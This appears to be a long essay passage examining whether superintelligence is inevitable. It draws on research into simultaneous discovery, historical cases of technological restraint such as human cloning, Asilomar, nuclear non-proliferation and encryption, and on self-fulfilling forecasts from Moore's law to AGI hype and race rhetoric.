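In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone, and on the same day Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice describing an almost identical design. Bell's was the fifth filing recorded that day and Gray's the thirty-ninth.

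The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 such coincidences in 1922. They suggested, in a question that Kelly (2010) quotes, that the electric railroad was inevitable once people had railroads and electric motors. Robert Merton, who found 261 examples in 1961, argued that it is discoveries made only once that are "requiring special explanation". The historian John Hedley Brooke explains that Merton regarded these as "forestalled multiples", which someone else would have made if the first discoverer had not published. Merton's evidence was that scientists care intensely about being first, as people do when they expect rivals.

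Lists of examples cannot show how common the pattern is. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter tried to measure this by looking for rival inventors of about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. He found at least one other workable description or serious attempt for 105 of them, and more than one success or near-success for 72. The rate hardly varied between periods or between fields such as chemistry and electronics. He had trouble deciding which efforts were independent. Thomas Hancock, for example, developed his vulcanisation process after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber.

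AI is making it even harder to judge whether discoveries are independent. Scientific American describes two papers with overlapping results that researchers submitted three hours and 18 minutes apart. The same AI had helped with both. One of the researchers was not surprised, because "everybody has access to it". Such a coincidence is weak evidence that a discovery was bound to happen, but it suggests that one group would achieve little by holding a result back.

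The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviewed studies that begin with ordinary research instead of famous inventions. They give much lower rates:

- Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in 1966. Most had been beaten to a result at some point in their careers, but only 1.2 per cent said it had already happened on their current project. If projects were half finished on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent.
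- Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used a databank in which biologists deposit models of proteins before publishing them, which reveals when two teams have done the same work. This happened for 2.9 per cent of proteins between 1999 and 2017.
- Painter and colleagues looked for new technical words in papers on evolutionary medicine. Of 3,488 words that later papers took up, 5.6 per cent had entered the field in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks this overstates independent discovery, because one author could have written both papers.
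- Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected 1,329 American rulings on who had invented something first. Even if every ruling involved a true coincidence, Clancy calculates, only about 0.02 per cent of successful patent applications faced one.

Clancy then asked how long a discovery would stay missing if the person who made it had given up. Suppose that someone else has the same small chance of making it every year. His method gives these results, which I extend here to a century:

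| Yearly chance that someone else makes the discovery | Still missing after 20 years | Still missing after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (his rough upper estimate for patented inventions) | 85% | 45% |
| 2% | 67% | 13% |
| 3% | 54% | 5% |
| 10% (his illustration for an important idea) | 12% | less than 0.01% |

Important problems attract more people. In the protein data, the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Clancy concludes that major discoveries would have been made even without the people who made them, but that minor ones might not have been. This also explains why Potter found so many rivals for famous inventions.

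Superintelligence surely belongs to the trunk, since so many people already expect it to matter. The research on simultaneous discovery is therefore good evidence that no single scientist or company could prevent superintelligence by declining to work on it. But the people behind the yearly chances in the table were free to work, and employers, patent offices or colleagues rewarded them for being first. A ban would aim to lower those chances by reducing the number of people looking.

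### Isolated civilisations and the missing cart

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, his civilisation and the Aztecs' had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues list features the two shared, including irrigated farming, street grids around public squares, the concept of zero, currency, tax officials and professional armies. They infer that a problem societies face often has only one efficient solution.

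The similarities between the Old World and the Americas are striking, but they come from closer to two independent trials than to dozens. The peoples of Europe, Asia and North Africa exchanged crops, tools and ideas for thousands of years, so their shared technologies do not count as separate inventions. The Spanish, for example, owed their zero to Indian mathematicians, whose work reached Europe through the Arab world.

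The wheel is an awkward case for determinists. Drago, relying on a history blog, points out that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. They had suitable roads, including a raised Maya causeway at Cobá that ran almost perfectly straight for over sixty miles. The usual explanation is that Mesoamericans had no animals strong enough to pull a cart. Drago replies that people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows, and that the Incas used llamas to carry loads but never to pull them.

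His reply is reasonable, though it makes the missing step look easier than it was. Europeans had used carts for thousands of years before the wheelbarrow became common there, around the thirteenth century. That delay is evidence against the view that inventions appear soon after their prerequisites, but it also means Mesoamericans may simply not have thought of the wheelbarrow. As far as anyone knows, no ruler considered carts and forbade them. The case therefore shows that a useful technology can go unused for centuries, but it is little evidence about whether people can refuse one on purpose.

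Some modern inventions also came long after they became possible. In an essay excerpted in (Roughly) Daily, Potter cites the historian Joan Bromberg's finding that everything needed for the maser, the forerunner of the laser, existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined it. Barnett and colleagues instead cite GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, about two years after they estimate that enough computing power became available. Both examples are real, so anyone who claims that invention "follows quickly" needs to explain cases like the maser.

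### If history ran again

These delays would matter more if they changed the course of later history. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, traces the term to the idea that a small early advantage or a few random shocks can do this. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying the history of life, and thought that the slightest early change would lead to a radically different outcome. Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, considers whether the same is true of technology and concludes that path dependence is "probably quite strong, but not without limits".

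Nobody can rerun history, but wars have temporarily split science into separate communities. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger studied what happened after 1914, when journals from enemy countries began arriving more than a year late. The share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85 per cent. Judging by paper titles, the two sides' work also grew less alike each year until the war ended. If the next discoveries had been obvious to everyone, both sides should have kept making the same ones.

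The Cold War lasted longer. George Borjas and Kirk Doran found that American mathematicians cited Soviet work much more after the Soviet Union collapsed, which suggests they had been missing something useful. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for twenty years when he learned from a Soviet colleague that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on similar problems. Yet the newly available Soviet ideas had no obvious large effect on the overall quality of mathematics. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may have crossed the Iron Curtain anyway, or that both sides may have found them independently.

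His case for strong path dependence also rests on the number of possible technologies. Inventors often combine existing things, and even a modest number of parts allows far more combinations than anyone could try, so people explore only a small and rather haphazard selection. A few inventions then gain an early lead, often by luck, and attract the money and users that keep them ahead.

Nature and foresight limit how differently technology could have developed. Most combinations may be useless, in which case inventors who start in different places will keep arriving at the few that work. Electricity, for example, behaves the same way for everyone who studies it. People can also foresee that a design will be poor and abandon it before building it, which biological evolution cannot do. Clancy expects that the order, timing and details of technologies would differ if history were rerun, but suspects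 that the major ones would eventually appear.

Clancy's conclusion is close to Bostrom's conjecture and depends on a similar condition. In *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, he discusses a model in which people occasionally combine random objects and keep whatever proves useful. After a very long period of slow growth, the number of useful inventions explodes, with or without a profit motive. An industrial revolution is inevitable somewhere in this model, provided people are free to tinker. The model does not cover a society that works hard to stop one kind of tinkering.

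### Maas's list of refusals

Refusals are harder to study because unbuilt technologies leave few traces. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas began collecting cases for a research project, which he described in the Verfassungsblog essay *Paths Untaken* (2022). He looked for technologies that people had delayed, decided not to build, or abandoned after development, especially ones that had seemed strategically promising. He included decisions by one country, agreements among several, and restraint imposed by outsiders.

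Maas found that the reasons varied widely. Investors in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Soviet officials cancelled an early computer network called OGAS. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Sometimes officials thought a project too expensive, unworkable or redundant, and sometimes a quarrel between departments ended it. In a few cases, Maas thinks, they held back because of the dangers, a treaty, their country's reputation or public pressure.

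Those few cases matter most here because a ban on superintelligence would have to rest on similar reasons. A sawmill that nobody built because of a legal misunderstanding shows that technologies can fail to appear, but only an extreme determinist would deny that.

The collection is also unfinished. In forum comments, Maas said that an early version had about 160 candidate cases, that many needed much further investigation, and that his ratings of their relevance to advanced AI were subjective. Some examples in his essay look weaker on inspection. He lists Project West Ford, an American plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit for radio communication, among the abandoned technologies, but the United States put the needles into orbit in 1963 and lost interest in repeating the experiment partly because communications satellites worked better. He attributes the decline of early electric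 cars to buyers who thought petrol engines more masculine, but the batteries of the time also stored far less energy than a tank of petrol.

The research group AI Impacts keeps a list of "resisted technological temptations" that separates the cases it has investigated from those that are merely plausible. It has investigated geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly.

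We can't work out how often restraint succeeds from either Maas's list or Potter's. Potter started from inventions that changed history, so his list could not include one that people refused, while Maas looked specifically for refusals and delays. Calculating a success rate would require a list of all the technologies that people seriously tried to stop, chosen without knowing how the attempts turned out. Without such a list, a few cases are worth examining closely.

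### Human cloning

After scientists in Edinburgh cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, many people assumed that a human clone would soon follow. In *the myth of technological inevitability*, the political scientist Dave Karpf revisited the predictions WIRED magazine published between 1997 and 2002. In 1998 it ran an essay by Richard Seed, a physicist who had announced that he would clone a human being. Seed wrote, "There's no way you can stop science." In February 2001 WIRED promised on its cover that someone would clone a human within twelve months. The president of a cloning company told the magazine that the procedure was "too bloody easy", so someone had probably done it already.

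More than two decades later, no one is known to have cloned a person. President Clinton had stopped federal funding for the research, and other governments took similar steps. WIRED expected a rogue laboratory to carry on in secret, but Karpf argues that a whole team would have had to deceive its university's ethics board, falsify its annual reports and risk being fired to pursue a procedure that had taken 277 attempts to produce one sheep.

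That last figure complicates the case, because technical difficulty probably explains much of the early failure to clone humans. People did not simply decline to use a technology that already worked. But difficulty has become a weaker explanation since 2018, when researchers in Shanghai announced that they had cloned two macaque monkeys. The bans and the general disgust have persisted, even though rich people who wanted a clone could presumably have paid for one.

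### Recombinant DNA after Asilomar

After biologists learned to join genes from different organisms, they paused some of their own experiments. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments, including some that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses. Scientists largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules that grew stricter with the estimated risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should remain off limits.

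In 1976 the American government turned these recommendations into guidelines for the researchers it funded. It began relaxing them within a few years, as experience suggested the risks were smaller than people had feared. By 1978 scientists had used altered bacteria to make human insulin.

Asilomar is good evidence that competitive researchers can stop when they are worried, even with Nobel Prizes at stake. They never meant to stop for good, so it doesn't show that they could. The broad pause lasted about seven months, and the participants knew one another and mostly depended on public money. Asilomar's clearest success was changing the conditions under which people developed the technology, which is closer to differential technological development than to relinquishment.

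### Nuclear weapons and the forecasts of the 1960s

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There are nine today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, and many other countries stopped at an earlier stage. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that Maas counts as undertaken or considered.

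Kennedy made his forecast while arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests, and he attached a condition to it, "unless we are successful". Governments then changed the circumstances it depended on. They signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and sent inspectors to check civilian reactors. The United States promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their programmes. Nobody can say how many nuclear powers there would have been without these measures, but it is hard to believe there would have been only nine.

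Barnett and colleagues use nuclear weapons as their main evidence for the opposite view, since many countries did build them. Both readings are correct. Most countries that could have built nuclear weapons have not, but one had done so by 1945, during a world war and before any attempt at an international ban. The claim that superintelligence is inevitable is about whether anyone will build the first one, so the history of proliferation, which begins after the first bomb, is not direct evidence about it.

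### Encryption

The American government tried to control strong encryption and clearly failed. Officials classed encryption software as a munition, which made it a crime to export it without a licence. In 1993 they proposed the Clipper chip, which would scramble phone calls but leave the government a way to listen in. Barnett and colleagues report that these efforts collapsed within five years as the software spread across the internet.

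Companies and civil liberties groups fought the Clipper chip, and the US government had dropped it by 1996. Export restrictions on encryption lasted somewhat longer. Prosecutors spent three years investigating Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, then closed the case without charging him. Meanwhile, his supporters had printed the program's code as a book, which they could legally send abroad for others to scan. The government lifted most of the export restrictions in 2000.

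Controls of this kind had little chance of working. The mathematics was already public, a program could be copied a million times at almost no cost, and other countries had no duty to enforce American export law. Barnett and colleagues give an older example, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, which failed when people smuggled the designs out. In both cases one government was trying to keep an existing technology to itself, so neither shows what would happen if many governments agreed not to create one.

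### The determinist replies

Determinists can respond to cases of restraint by saying that people had a substitute, that the advantage would have come too slowly to matter, or that the technology will still arrive.

Substitutes do explain many cases. Armies that gave up death dust still had other bombs, and people who cannot have a clone can usually have a child another way. For American allies, US protection was a partial substitute for their own nuclear weapons. But the United States offered that protection partly to keep its allies non-nuclear, so this substitute was itself a result of policy. The example also suggests that a government that wants superintelligence mainly because it fears a rival's might accept, as a substitute, reliable evidence that the rival isn't building it.

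The benefits of cloning would come slowly, which explains well why societies have held back from it, as Barnett and colleagues point out in a 2025 essay. Slow benefits also explain some of the reluctance about geoengineering, but not the failure to use vaccine challenge trials against COVID-19. AI Impacts estimates that this failure cost between $1 trillion and $10 trillion and led to between 100,000 and a million deaths. Those figures are rough, but the benefit would have come within months, and a country with an earlier vaccine could have reopened its economy before its rivals. Britain did run a small challenge trial in 2021, but vaccines were already in use by then. The failure to use challenge trials earlier may be the best counterexample to the claim that people always take a quick and enormous advantage, although a testing method offers much less than a new weapon or a new source of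 labour.

The reply that delay is not prevention is the hardest to answer, because any refusal that has lasted so far could still end. Japan's restrictions on guns lasted for more than two centuries and then ended. The Technium, a blog by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, describes a similar case with the video phone. An artist sketched one in 1878, the German post office demonstrated working models in 1938, and AT&T put booths in New York after the 1964 World's Fair. The service peaked at only about 500 subscribers, and AT&T cancelled it after ten years. Almost everyone now has a video phone, so anyone who had cited it in 1975 as a technology that people had rejected would have been wrong.

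The same reply would have worked just as well if video phones had never returned, since a determinist could always ask for more time.

### What would count against inevitability?

Kelly admits in *Progression of the Inevitable* that a convincing proof would require running history more than once. A determinist can still make a testable claim. One such claim is that somebody will build a technology within thirty years, even against organised opposition, if it is feasible and the people able to build it expect a large advantage within ten years and have no good substitute. Researchers could look for technologies that met these conditions. Several clear cases in which nobody built the technology would be strong evidence against the claim.

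Drago's charge that the thesis is unfalsifiable is correct whenever its defenders specify these conditions afterwards or set no time limit. Merton's forestalled multiples carry a similar risk, because even a discovery made by one person can count as support for his rule if it is treated as a multiple that was interrupted. His idea is testable only because researchers like Hill and Stein can count how many teams were working on the same problem.

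It is also possible to protect the thesis by choosing which societies to count. Maas calls this the "no true Scotland" argument. In *No True Scotland* (2026), he examines five standards that people use, often without noticing, to decide which societies were technological enough to be evidence:

- *Familiar trappings*, such as pyramids, roads and armies. If a society qualifies by having certain technologies, the finding that all qualifying societies developed them is circular.
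- *Lasting monuments.* This favours people who built in stone. The Kushans put up wooden towers at least 400 feet high in what is now Peshawar, and lightning burned them down.
- *Good treatment of people.* Oppressive societies also invented things, and many early states left their subjects shorter and less healthy.
- *Survival.* Some states with elaborate technology fell to peoples who lacked it, and counting only the survivors biases the sample.
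- *A contribution to the industrial revolution.* Maas takes this standard most seriously, but historians disagree about whether coal, population, printing or something else made the difference, so they cannot agree on which earlier societies contributed.

He recommends including societies by default and then judging how much each case can teach. That seems right, and it applies to both sides. Barnett and colleagues cannot count Aztec street grids as evidence of convergence and then dismiss the absence of Aztec carts because the Aztecs were too unlike us. But including a case does not settle how much weight it deserves. The economist Robert Heilbroner, whom Maas quotes, thought that capitalism acts as an "economic force field" that makes technology develop more regularly than it did in ancient China or Rome. If he was right, two centuries without guns on a group of islands is weak evidence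 about what competing companies and states will do now.

### AI beside the restrained cases

AI's history includes cases like those Maas collects. Researchers may have neglected neural networks, the basis of today's systems, for decades because the available hardware and funding favoured programs built from explicit rules. In the early 1990s the American defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. These events probably affected when AI arrived, but they did not prevent it. They look more like the accidents of funding in Clancy's review than a decision that AI was too dangerous.

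Maas does not think his cases make restraint on AI likely. Countries have found it easiest to drop a technology when it needed a long and uncertain programme with nothing to sell along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He judged in 2022 that these conditions were missing or weaker for AI. The first applies even less now, because AI companies earn large revenues from each generation of models while they work on the next. The second does not hold either, because no single body could stop all the companies and governments now developing AI, whereas DARPA could end its programme with one decision.

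The most advanced AI is physically more like nuclear weapons than encryption. Developers need large numbers of specialised chips and buildings that use a great deal of electricity, and inspectors could look for both, as they do for uranium enrichment plants. Once trained, however, a model is a file that a thief could copy as easily as Zimmermann's supporters copied PGP, so controls on AI are more likely to work before training than after it.

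Governments have sometimes kept a technology but refused its most extreme form. The United States, for example, kept its nuclear weapons but did not build Teller's giant bomb. A country could likewise keep using AI in hospitals and offices while refusing to build a superintelligence. But the giant bomb would have added little military value, because smaller bombs could destroy nearly every military target. Each step towards superintelligence, however, may bring new uses that its builders want.

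A ban on superintelligence would also have to meet a higher standard than nuclear treaties have. Having nine nuclear powers instead of the fifteen or twenty Kennedy feared is a considerable achievement, because each additional one makes war more dangerous. But if a single superintelligence could escape control or give its owner power over everyone else, an agreement that stopped all but nine countries from building one would have failed.

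## Can a forecast of inevitability help to bring itself about?

Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, helped found the company partly because he thought nobody could stop AI from being developed. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit, Altman wrote that preventing humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If it was "going to happen anyway", he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. OpenAI was announced that December, so his belief had helped add another group trying to build the technology.

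A forecast can help bring itself about without anyone intending it. Investors put money into a technology they expect to succeed, students train for it, and officials write plans that assume it will arrive. These actions make its arrival more likely. Technology and Society quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who observed that even if technology does not drive history, it matters that "influential people believe that it does".

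### Merton's bank

Merton (1948) named the phenomenon in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, using the example of a run on a sound bank. His definition requires the initial belief to be false.

Forecasts about technology rarely fit that definition so neatly. Nobody can say whether "superintelligence is coming" was false before people began to act on it. It is easier to ask how much the odds depend on what people believe. Let R(x) be the probability that a technology arrives by some date if everyone believes that the probability is x. Here are three imaginary technologies:

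| Technology | R if people believe 5% | R if people believe 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Belief makes no difference | 95% | 95% |
| People build it only if they expect it | 5% | 95% |
| People prevent it if they expect it | 95% | 5% |

Suppose one technology has a 95 per cent chance of being developed whatever people believe, while a second has whatever chance people believe it has. A forecaster who persuades everyone that the probability is 95 per cent will be right about both, but would also have been right about the second after persuading everyone that it was 5 per cent. Only the first could be inevitable, and an accurate forecast of 95 per cent does not show which of the two it was about.

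### From promise to requirement

A bank run can be over in a day, but a new technology may take decades to develop, and enthusiasm seldom lasts that long. In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) proposed an explanation for how a promise can outlast it. His central claim is that "promises are converted into requirements". He studied this in a research project at the chemical company AKZO, in the growth of a field around membrane technology, and in the worldwide race for high-definition television. At AKZO, expectations shaped what the researchers worked on and protected the project.

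Suppose some engineers say that a new membrane could halve the cost of desalinating water within ten years. A ministry funds them on the condition that they meet that target. A pump manufacturer designs equipment for the new membrane, and a rival laboratory adopts the same target to keep up. Five years later, a manager who is missing the target is failing at her job, even if the original promise never convinced her.

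The social scientist Pierre-Benoît Joly, in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, describes a similar sequence. People start with several options, promote one as the best future, turn it into a set of requirements, and then treat it as a necessity. Promoters often add that there will be no place for latecomers. Options that nobody funds early become "dead options", while the favoured one gets cheaper and better as more people use it. Joly's example is genetically modified crops, which he says locked ecological farming methods out of agricultural research. He does not think the process is fully deterministic, because farmers, consumers and even genes may not behave as the promoters expected. Joly and Le Renard (2021) later wrote that such promises help create expectations in which a new technology "appears as a necessity".

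The race to develop high-definition television shows how much a technology can differ from what was promised. Japanese engineers had developed an analogue system, and in 1986 European companies and governments began a rival one, HD-MAC, because they feared losing the industry. Europe abandoned HD-MAC in 1993, after American work on digital television had made it look obsolete. High-definition television did arrive, but as a digital technology that neither Japan nor Europe had set out to build.

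### Moore's law becomes a timetable

Writers on innovation often cite Moore's law as an example of a self-fulfilling technical forecast. Mollick (2006) traced its history in *Establishing Moore's Law* and found that it was a series of different forecasts, and that people began to plan by it only after it was well known.

Gordon Moore, a chemist at Fairchild Semiconductor, made the first forecast in 1965, and his reasoning was mainly economic. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon over more of them, but it also makes it more likely that a flaw will ruin the chip. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some intermediate number of components. Moore plotted five values of this number from the past few years, saw that it was doubling annually, and predicted that it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

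The prediction proved quite accurate. In 1975 Moore, who had by then co-founded Intel, forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by 1980. Engineers had gained much from cleverer circuit layouts, but he knew that companies were developing a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device, that would leave little space to save. Natural background radiation interfered with these memories, and they failed. Growth slowed almost immediately instead of after five years, so Moore was right about the new rate but overestimated the number of components.

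Gordon Moore later said of his 1975 forecast, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it". If he was right, faith in Moore's law cannot explain the first decade of the trend.

That faith grew after 1977, when Moore's business partner Robert Noyce published two popular articles containing Moore's graph. Moore had plotted only chips near the limit of what manufacturers could make, and he found hardly any between 1965 and 1968, which left a gap. Noyce omitted this qualification, so readers saw nearly twenty years of uninterrupted growth. Mollick thinks these articles probably gave the public its idea of an exact law, though he admits this is hard to prove. Later writers also changed what the law measured, from the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component to the density of memory chips and then the speed of processors.

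From the late 1970s the pace became much steadier. Mollick plotted 43 memory chips from then until the mid-1990s and found that their density doubled about every 26 months. He argues that foreign competition played a critical role. Manufacturers had settled on similar products and production methods, which made it easier for new companies to enter the market. One company's memory chips could replace another's, so a manufacturer that was late with the next generation had little else to offer buyers.

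American companies lost most of the memory chip market to Japanese ones in the 1980s. They responded partly by organising joint research, and in the early 1990s their trade association published a national roadmap for the industry. By the end of the decade, companies from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had joined the effort. The roadmap set out the dimensions that chips should have up to fifteen years ahead, and listed what this would require from the makers of materials, printing machines and test equipment. It marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet.

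A company that made lenses for printing circuits could therefore start work on a finer lens years in advance, confident that chip makers would want it and that other suppliers would have matching products ready. There was little benefit in finishing early, since the lens needed chemicals that could record a finer image, but a company that finished late could lose a whole generation of sales.

In *Dominance of the Digital (1990–2016)*, Misa (2019) calls Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy that cooperation between companies sustained from 1975 to 2005. He writes that companies "all aimed exactly where their peers were aiming". The number of transistors on a chip rose from roughly 2,000 to 600 million over those thirty years, about eighteen doublings. Misa's account fits the years of the roadmaps very well, but it fits the late 1970s less well if Moore was right that nobody was planning by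 his forecast.

### Was the pace already in the silicon?

In *Moore's Law and Technological Determinism* (2005), the historian of computing Paul Ceruzzi thought that his colleagues had been too quick to dismiss determinism. Chips had improved steadily for forty years through many political and social changes, and he saw society adapting to their progress much more than directing it.

An article in Bits&Chips argues that Moore's law was "in a way" inevitable. Solar cells, batteries and DNA sequencing have become cheaper along similar curves, so the article concludes that the cause must lie in science and technology themselves. On this view, Soviet engineers completely cut off from the West, or aliens in another galaxy, would also have reduced the cost of computing exponentially, though perhaps at a different pace.

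The early history gives this view some support, since the trend began before the belief did. For decades, shrinking a transistor also made it cheaper and faster, so any society that wanted computers had good reasons to keep shrinking them. The comparison with solar cells is weaker evidence that choice matters little, since government support helped make the cells cheap.

The concession about pace is also larger than it looks. At four years per doubling, eighteen doublings take 72 years, so a world that started in 1975 would reach the chips of 2005 in 2047. That 42-year delay may be trivial to someone asking what any civilisation would eventually invent, but it matters to people who would spend much of their lives waiting.

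The industry's belief in a forecast also sometimes failed to make it come true. In the late 1970s many manufacturers expected photolithography, which prints circuits with light, to become useless by the mid-1980s, and some spent heavily on replacements. Engineers kept improving photolithography, and it remained in use for decades after its predicted end. In 2015 Intel admitted that its doubling time had stretched to about two and a half years, although companies had planned around a shorter cycle. The roadmaps help explain why the industry kept to its schedule for so long, but they could not make the next step physically possible.

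### "Deep hype" and artificial general intelligence

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that something similar is happening with artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Ordinary hype is short-lived and often ends in disappointment. With "deep hype", promoters promise that AGI will transform civilisation at some unspecified time, so people can hardly check the promise now, and investors keep funding the technology.

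The study examines public statements and documents from AGI's leading promoters and sorts the uncertainties around AGI into nine groups. Four are about what AGI means, what it would do, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on governance, the economy, international politics, human survival and ethics.

Belsunces Gonçalves describes a loop in which vivid pictures of the future attract venture capital, and large investments then make those pictures look more credible. Promoters can offer these pictures, which Belsunces Gonçalves calls "sociotechnical fictions", because so much is uncertain. Audiences mistake them for technical knowledge because they come from scientists and technology companies. OpenAI, for example, raised up to $40 billion in April 2025, at the time the largest private funding round for a technology startup, although researchers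 had not agreed on what AGI was. OpenAI and Microsoft had reportedly agreed on a financial definition, under which AGI would be achieved once it had generated at least $100 billion in profits. According to the study, the loop makes one future seem unavoidable and resistance to it futile.

This is a plausible account of how belief attracts investment, but the evidence is thin. Belsunces Gonçalves gives no rule for choosing the statements, so they illustrate the loop without showing how common it is. He also does not try to distinguish investors who were motivated by the promises from those who were motivated by improvements in the models.

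Some of the promises are also easier to check than the theory implies. The study's "shifting timelines" include a 2011 estimate by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, that there was a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028. But in 2023 Legg was still giving the same odds for the same date.

Belsunces Gonçalves describes AGI as "almost entirely speculative" and says that deep hype often produces no tangible progress, yet also says that these fictions help to bring technologies into existence. AI's recent results in mathematics are tangible progress. If money raised on promises of AGI helped to pay for them, those promises were partly self-fulfilling, and calling them fictions is misleading. The study may therefore understate how much such forecasts can help to bring about.

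Frightening forecasts can attract money too. In *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, Audétat (2022) asks why pessimistic stories about AI have been so successful, and argues that promises are part of innovation, not just an aid to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, now wants governments to stop superintelligence, but in 2023 Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI and helping DeepMind find funding when few investors took the idea seriously.

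### Races against absent rivals

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who study AI's effects on society at Cambridge, argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race can create one. They distinguished the dangers of talking about a race, of racing, and of somebody winning. Even if nobody is racing yet, the talk can persuade leaders that safety work would delay them too much and that foreign researchers are enemies. In the trust game described earlier, it would make each developer think the other is less likely to hold back, perhaps enough to make racing the better choice.

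The atomic bomb is a sobering precedent because work on it continued after the Allies learned that Germany was not racing to build one. American and émigré scientists had urged the United States to pursue the bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. The fear was reasonable in 1939, but by 1942 the German army had given up on having a bomb in time for the war. Allied intelligence found strong evidence of this in late 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards, but nearly all his colleagues stayed, and they tested a bomb the following July. By then the project had its own factories, and the government had another enemy to use the weapon against.

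In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the popular claim that the United States and China are in a decisive race to superintelligence. He thinks the evidence for such a race is weak and that repeating the claim makes a real one more likely. Belsunces Gonçalves also connects race rhetoric with Stargate, a $500 billion American plan for AI infrastructure that its backers say is needed to stay competitive.

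People may also talk about a race because they are already in one. Chinese and American companies compete for customers, and each government wants its industry to lead. But a government can want better AI for its factories and army without trying to build superintelligence. A rival that confuses the two aims may provoke that government into starting the project the rival fears.

### Véliz on predictions and power

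The philosopher Carissa Véliz treats many predictions as attempts to gain power. *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (Véliz, 2026) responds to a week of alarming claims by prominent technologists. Its example is a prediction of more than a 10 per cent chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030. Véliz writes that most predictions "contain veiled orders". An executive who calls his product the most important in history wants people to buy it, and their purchases would help make the claim true. An executive who says AI is terrifying may want the public to give him more power so that he can control what he is building.

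Véliz argues that predictions fulfil themselves only if people believe them and act accordingly. She gives the example of smart glasses, which failed in the market before, and writes that "we can make them fail again". She advises people to ask who is making a prediction, what evidence supports it and who would benefit if others believed it. She wants AI to use less energy and respect people's autonomy, but she does not want to stop it or even slow it down.

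Unlike smart glasses, however, a superintelligence might not need millions of willing customers. A few hundred investors, executives and officials could fund one even if everyone else thought the idea absurd. In that case, public disbelief in the forecast would do much less to stop the project than it does to stop a consumer product.

A prediction is not false just because the speaker profits from it. Véliz calls the record of predictions about disruptive technology "abysmal", but in the predictions about AI that Todd scored, company leaders were more accurate than superforecasters, who had much less to gain. Ignoring the leaders because of their interests would have made it harder to foresee what AI could soon do. Those predictions were about abilities and revenue, though, not about whether anyone could stop the technology.

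Recruiters who call an outcome certain while asking for help deserve scrutiny, as when Mechanize invited engineers to hasten the inevitable. Marxists had long faced the question of why anyone should work for a revolution that is bound to happen. The philosopher G. A. Cohen took up this question in 1986 and answered that the revolution might be bound to happen *because* enough workers would see good reason to join it, in which case their efforts are part of what makes it certain.

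The same reasoning could make a recruitment appeal for AI consistent, if enough engineers will always accept interesting, well-paid work. But "inevitable" would then be a forecast that people will choose the outcome, not a claim that their choices make no difference. The recruiter is also trying to influence those choices, so he is not a neutral observer.

### Leaving the queue

A self-fulfilling forecast can be very hard to escape even when the outcome is not inevitable. In a bank run started by a false rumour, even a depositor who knows that the bank was sound yesterday should withdraw her money, because if everyone else does so first, she will get nothing. Bank runs became much rarer in the United States after the government began to insure deposits in the 1930s, because insured depositors no longer risked losing their money by leaving it in the bank. Merton used this example to argue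 that deliberate changes to institutions can stop a forecast from fulfilling itself.

A chief executive who privately thinks the race to superintelligence is a mistake is in much the same position as a depositor during a bank run. She may keep racing because she expects her rivals to, and persuading her that superintelligence was never inevitable would not change what they are doing. She would need something comparable to deposit insurance, such as inspections that gave her good reason to believe her rivals had stopped too.

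Believing that a technology is inevitable can also slow its development. An investor who is sure that superintelligence will arrive may decide to let others pay for the expensive early research and buy the result later. If enough investors reason this way, their belief delays superintelligence.

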